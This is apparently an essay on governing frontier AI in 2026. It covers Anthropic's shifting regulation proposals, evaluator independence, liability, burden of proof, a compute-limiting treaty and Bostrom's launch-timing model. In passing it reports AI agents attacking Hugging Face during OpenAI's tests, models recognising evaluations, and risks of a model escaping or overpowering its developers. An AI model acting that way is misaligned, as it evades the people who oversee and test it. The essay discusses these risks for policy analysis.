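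Anthropic has taken three different positions since June. That month Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed regulating AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a certain amount of computing power, and the government could block or reverse its release. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's accompanying framework required evaluators without financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them. Anthropic also wanted Congress to override state laws only with federal rules at least as strict. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in that plan cannot block a release.

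In October, Politico published a weaker bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The expected harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer, and either exceed $1 billion or involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Evaluators would register with the department, and the developers they checked could pay them.

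Amodei's November outline is much stricter. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and each leading company would have to admit resident evaluators. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as saying that the government should be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" if the risk to the public is unacceptable. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions. Amodei also calls for limits on the pace of AI development.

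| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators who meet federal requirements | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed organisations |
| Blocking a model | Easier than under Anthropic's draft, according to critics | The government must win a court order against release or use | The government may block release, internal use or training |
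| State safety laws | Largely overridden | Largely overridden, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | States mostly free to go further |

Of these, only the November outline clearly covers the decision an outsider faces before next spring's training run. Even if the October draft had applied to training, its requirement of an *imminent* risk would have been almost impossible to meet before a run began. An unbuilt model may be many months from harming anyone, and the government would have to describe the harm to a judge without a model to test.

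None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting another bill, which her sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and want to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

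### Too weak, or "regulatory capture"?

Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's October draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that a court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model, and thought the draft would probably make a blocking order harder to obtain than it is under existing law. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so changing the rules would require another act of Congress.

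Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security, on models that escape and on automated AI research. Anthropic responded to the criticism by promising to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Amodei went further in November, saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

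Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft of the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the part that overrides state laws. A weak federal law that removes duties states have already imposed can leave the public with less assurance than no federal law.

Other critics think the rules would serve the companies that propose them. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to suit itself. Large companies can afford tests and evaluators more easily than new competitors can, and a limit on the pace of progress could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares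 to the public. But he reaches a different conclusion from Sacks, which is that AI should be regulated but the industry should not police itself.

The complaint about newcomers is weaker than it sounds, because the rules would apply only to companies that can already afford enormous training runs. The complaint about the leader's advantage is harder to dismiss. But the November plan's power to block training could also be used against Anthropic, which makes the plan an odd choice for a company that only wanted protection from its rivals. The October draft is better evidence of capture, because a company that the government might one day need to stop had written a bill that would make stopping that company difficult.

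### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

All these proposals depend on the evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need the expertise to test leading models and to recognise when a test has gone wrong, and they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, does not fit the second requirement well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, it would be $200 million a year for a firm with annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture's other business may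 matter more, because it has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude, and a damning report could hurt its own sales.

METR, which has six people inside Anthropic, has not traditionally charged developers for its evaluations. But in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

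METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was severe, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges is right about the access. Amodei compared resident evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them. Even bank supervisors can become too friendly with the people they watch. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a finance professor, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks before the financial crisis.

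METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. The public may then read a conclusion without the evidence for it. An evaluator can reduce this problem by saying whether the missing material makes the company look better or worse, as METR did in October.

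A company that chooses its own evaluator can also look for a lenient one. Suppose each of five evaluators independently has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe model. If a regulator assigns one at random, the model has a 20% chance of approval. If the company can try all five and publish only the most favourable result, the chance is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Bullock similarly argued that under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit.

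An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much it can matter who chooses and pays auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were well above it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

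The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Its auditors also measured smoke, which a second person can easily remeasure. Nobody has an equally reliable instrument for a model's hidden aims, so an honest AI evaluator may still be wrong. Skilled evaluators are scarce too. The most experienced people often work for the developers, and METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading on the Hugging Face attack to unreliable AI agents. Licensing would help only if the licensing body could recognize a competent evaluation. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what resident evaluators should see or how they should report it.

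### Liability and insurance

A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to invite inspection before anyone requires it. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI safety law. He does not think liability is enough on its own, and Mowshowitz agrees.

The main weakness of liability is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion plans a training run with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most 1% of its value, or $10 billion. If it considers only its liability, it will ignore 98% of the expected damage. Liability also could not be enforced after human extinction, because no one would be alive to bring a claim.

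If AI developers had to carry insurance, insurers would also have a reason to check their work. An insurer could inspect the safeguards before training and charge a careless developer more. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident at any reactor, but the law also caps what they owe. Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes.

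Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A developer would then pay for part of the catastrophic risk in advance, since it might not exist to pay after a catastrophe. If a court found that the carelessness behind the Hugging Face break-in could have led to a disaster, OpenAI could owe far more than the cost of the break-in.

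## Should building wait until safety has been shown?

Liability lets a developer build first and pay for the damage afterwards. A stricter rule would require the developer to show that its system is safe before building it. Suppose the best available evidence puts a planned system's chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere between 1% and 20%. That evidence is too weak for the developer to show that the risk is below 1%, or for objectors to show that it is above 20%, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer bears it, the system stays unbuilt, and if the objectors do, the developer goes ahead.

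The law places the burden of proof differently in different industries. An American company must submit a safety analysis and get a permit before it starts building a nuclear reactor. It can write and sell ordinary software without permission, and a person who thinks the software is harmful has to prove it. Companies have mostly developed AI under the rule for software.

### Waiting for consensus

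In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public support for going ahead. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and President Obama's adviser Susan Rice among the supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatures. Russell, who also signed, sees the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry that says its own technology might cause human extinction. He denies that it is a ban "in the usual sense".

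Russell is right that the statement shifts the burden of proof and does not forbid superintelligence forever. But it does not specify who would decide when scientists have reached a consensus. Expert estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty, so a strict reading could keep the prohibition in force for decades. Supporters can reply that such wide disagreement is a reason to wait. Before the Trinity test, physicists who had doubts could at least check one another's calculations.

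The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because people can want some regulation without objecting to the race. The 64% figure is better evidence, although it comes from a campaigning organisation's own poll.

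A prohibition also needs a threshold that inspectors can measure. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and nobody can tell from a training plan whether a model will be able to do that.

### What a ban would have to control

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that limits the computing power used to train AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some models that existed in 2025 were trained with more computing power than the upper limit allows. The company planning to use 100,000 chips next spring would pass that limit in about seven hours.

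The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 leading chips together outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 such chips cost about $500,000. If each can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% efficiency, they would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one.

The treaty would also restrict research, which its drafters admit is "normally a bad idea". They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^26 operations would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The coalition would begin with export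 controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and its members could escalate to disrupting a project in other ways.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

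The draft's limits on training may already be too late. They are meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research, because they don't stop people from running a dangerous model that has already been trained. Once such a model exists, the coalition would also have to control how people run models, which is more intrusive. In late 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

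The treaty could end once alignment research had succeeded consistently for several years and a single, globally monitored project was ready to build superintelligence with care. Yudkowsky and Soares oppose starting a joint project now. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares such a project to a collaboration of alchemists, who could not turn lead into gold however well they worked together. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the project's managers would keep refusing exciting proposals for decades. The operators at Chernobyl had failed to complete their safety test three times before the disaster, and NASA had delayed the space shuttle Challenger's last launch three times within days.

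Two disasters are weak evidence for a general rule, and NASA postponed one shuttle launch six times in 1995 before it flew. But the project that Scher and colleagues eventually want would face the same pressure to go ahead.

Saunders would put the burden of proof on developers without a general ban. He thinks nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, because the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that. Benefits ten times as large might be enough, but estimating the risk of catastrophe at 1% when it was really 10% would erase that whole margin.

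Saunders also ranks the evidence a developer could offer. Mathematical proof comes first, then a precise theory, then a safety case that scientists broadly accept. Arguments in which independent reviewers have found serious flaws rank near the bottom, and a general feeling that the system is fine ranks last. Anthropic's 2026 argument about misalignment would probably rank low, because METR found weaknesses in it.

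### No aeroplane was proved safe

When the Singularity Institute asked for proof of safety before anyone built advanced AI, critics answered that people do not develop technology that way. One of them wrote in an online discussion that nobody had proved the first aeroplane or space rocket safe, and that neither was safe. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and former research director of the Institute, made a fuller case in a 2010 essay republished by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology.

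Goertzel argued against what he called the "Scary Idea", that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He accepted that AI *could* do this, but he thought human values were fairly robust and expected AI to reach the level of a highly intelligent person gradually, before any sudden leap. He also doubted that anyone could define "safety" precisely enough to prove it. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and develop a theory of AI ethics by studying them. Humanity could then decide whether to continue or pause. He also argued that refusing to build advanced AI would leave people to die of diseases it could cure.

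Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had raised a related objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought people who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things and finish too late to be first. Another commenter replied that finishing sooner is pointless unless you know that your plan would lead to a good outcome.

The history of flight gives some support to both sides. The Wright brothers learned by building, as Goertzel recommended, but they made their machine controllable before they made it powerful. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had lost control, fallen and broken his neck, and *If a technology may introduce catastrophic risks, how do you develop it?* describes how the brothers responded by treating control as the main problem. They experimented with gliders for years before adding a motor, so that an engine failure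 would mean a slow descent and a safe landing.

Other people also learned from Lilienthal's death, but a large enough AI failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Suppose the first design of a new machine has a 50% chance of failing, and engineers halve that chance after each failure. Six failures bring it below 1%. For an aeroplane, that means six crashes. If the machine is an AI whose failure would kill everyone, there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to design the second one. A defender of the Institute made the same point about medicines, arguing that researchers don't need proof that a new drug is harmless because they can test it on rats, but would need proof if the test itself might poison every living thing.

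Much therefore depends on whether developers can learn enough about stronger systems from failures in weaker ones. Goertzel was right that AI would improve gradually and that researchers would have many early systems to study. The break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards afterwards. But models now often recognise when people are testing them, and a system that can overpower its developers will have opportunities that no weaker system had. Goertzel also did not say who could halt development after the early experiments, and he wrote in the same essay that the human race would not stop voluntarily.

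Aviation has since moved the burden of proof to manufacturers, who must satisfy a regulator that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), says that people do not tolerate airline crashes, "but we do tolerate significant AI failures".

### The price of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) turns Goertzel's point about grandmothers into a calculation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

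In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance x of failure, launching it now gives a longer expected life than never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

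Developers could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that this research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction, g, each year. Meanwhile people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year, which would fall to m₁ = 1/1,400 after a success. If the risk today is p₀, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

A negative answer means that it is best to launch at once.

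If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105, the expression in square brackets is 2.68, and its natural logarithm is 0.987. Dividing by 0.105 gives a delay of 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 19%. Waiting another year would lower it by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year, before they could benefit. The table applies the formula to other cases.

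| Risk today | Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | None | 50% |

If safety research barely helps, the model launches at once, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

The results depend heavily on counting only people who are alive now. In a hypothetical extension of the simple model, each person also values humanity's survival as much as 10,000 more years of their own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 12%, or to about 1% if survival is valued at 100,000 years. The model also measures only the average length of life. One reader pointed out that, by this measure, killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years each would be an improvement, since the average would rise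 from 40 years to 42.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ignores both future generations and consent. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom does say which people he is counting, and notes that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. In a note to the online version, he advises readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

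His advice is to move quickly until the system exists, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn fastest from the real system. This advice is least useful to an outsider who has to decide before training whether to trust the developer. It also assumes that a developer can safely keep and study a dangerous system, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how dangerous they were.

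Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later ones, drive the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, causing AI to advance explosively when the pause ended. He finds it less risky for the leading developer to use its own lead to take precautions, since that pause would end when a rival caught up. But he estimates that present leads are only a few months.

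### Slowing down together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon speed up AI research beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that research. By September it had 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, Sutskever, Legg and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement asks for the ability to slow all developers down together later, so they could sign it without accepting any duty to prove that their next system is safe.

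The companies' leaders went further in September. On the 8th, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours.

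Sam Altman told Fortune that a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he also said the industry could not push much further on capabilities without more progress on monitoring and alignment. He came close to accepting that developers bear the burden of proof, but he did not say how much progress would be enough or who would judge it.

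Altman expected the companies to announce a joint plan. The accord they signed at the White House later that month calls for monitoring and audits but not a slowdown. Amodei says competition law hinders some useful agreements, while Altman says OpenAI can act on safety without waiting for an exemption.

Anthropic has since let in resident evaluators and postponed its next large training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Amodei's proposal for a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its successors, based on the 14-day wait Anthropic already applies to itself. Amodei suggests the law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. So far the calls for a slowdown have produced delays of weeks, while METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

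The White House has resisted a general slowdown because it does not want the United States to lose its lead over China. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show they only wanted regulatory capture. Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets that challenge. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals were received coolly outside his company. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, but President Trump could veto any such law. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) presents the threat of a veto as a chance to pass lighter rules.

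Competition with China also limits what Amodei will support. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Scher and colleagues put that lead at about six months in 2025. If the missing safety work takes three years, a six-month pause would cover a sixth of it, and a longer pause would require an agreement with China.

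Amodei thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. ABC News reports that he compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The speed limit would be harder to verify, because satellites can photograph missile silos but nobody outside a company can see how fast its models are improving one another. The two governments would probably need checks on chips and data centres like those in the MIRI draft. Saunders argues that they should at least try to reach an agreement, because diplomacy takes few resources compared with racing and cannot succeed if nobody attempts it.

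On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

The plaintiffs in a civil case normally bear the burden of proof, and these plaintiffs hope to meet it with the defendants' own statements. Those statements are mostly opinions about future systems, though, and a judge may want evidence that the companies are breaking the law now. Private parties who sue under the state's unfair competition law must also show that they have lost money or property themselves, which is difficult when the main harm has not happened yet. Even if the plaintiffs win, the order would bind only the five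 companies, and developers in China could continue building.
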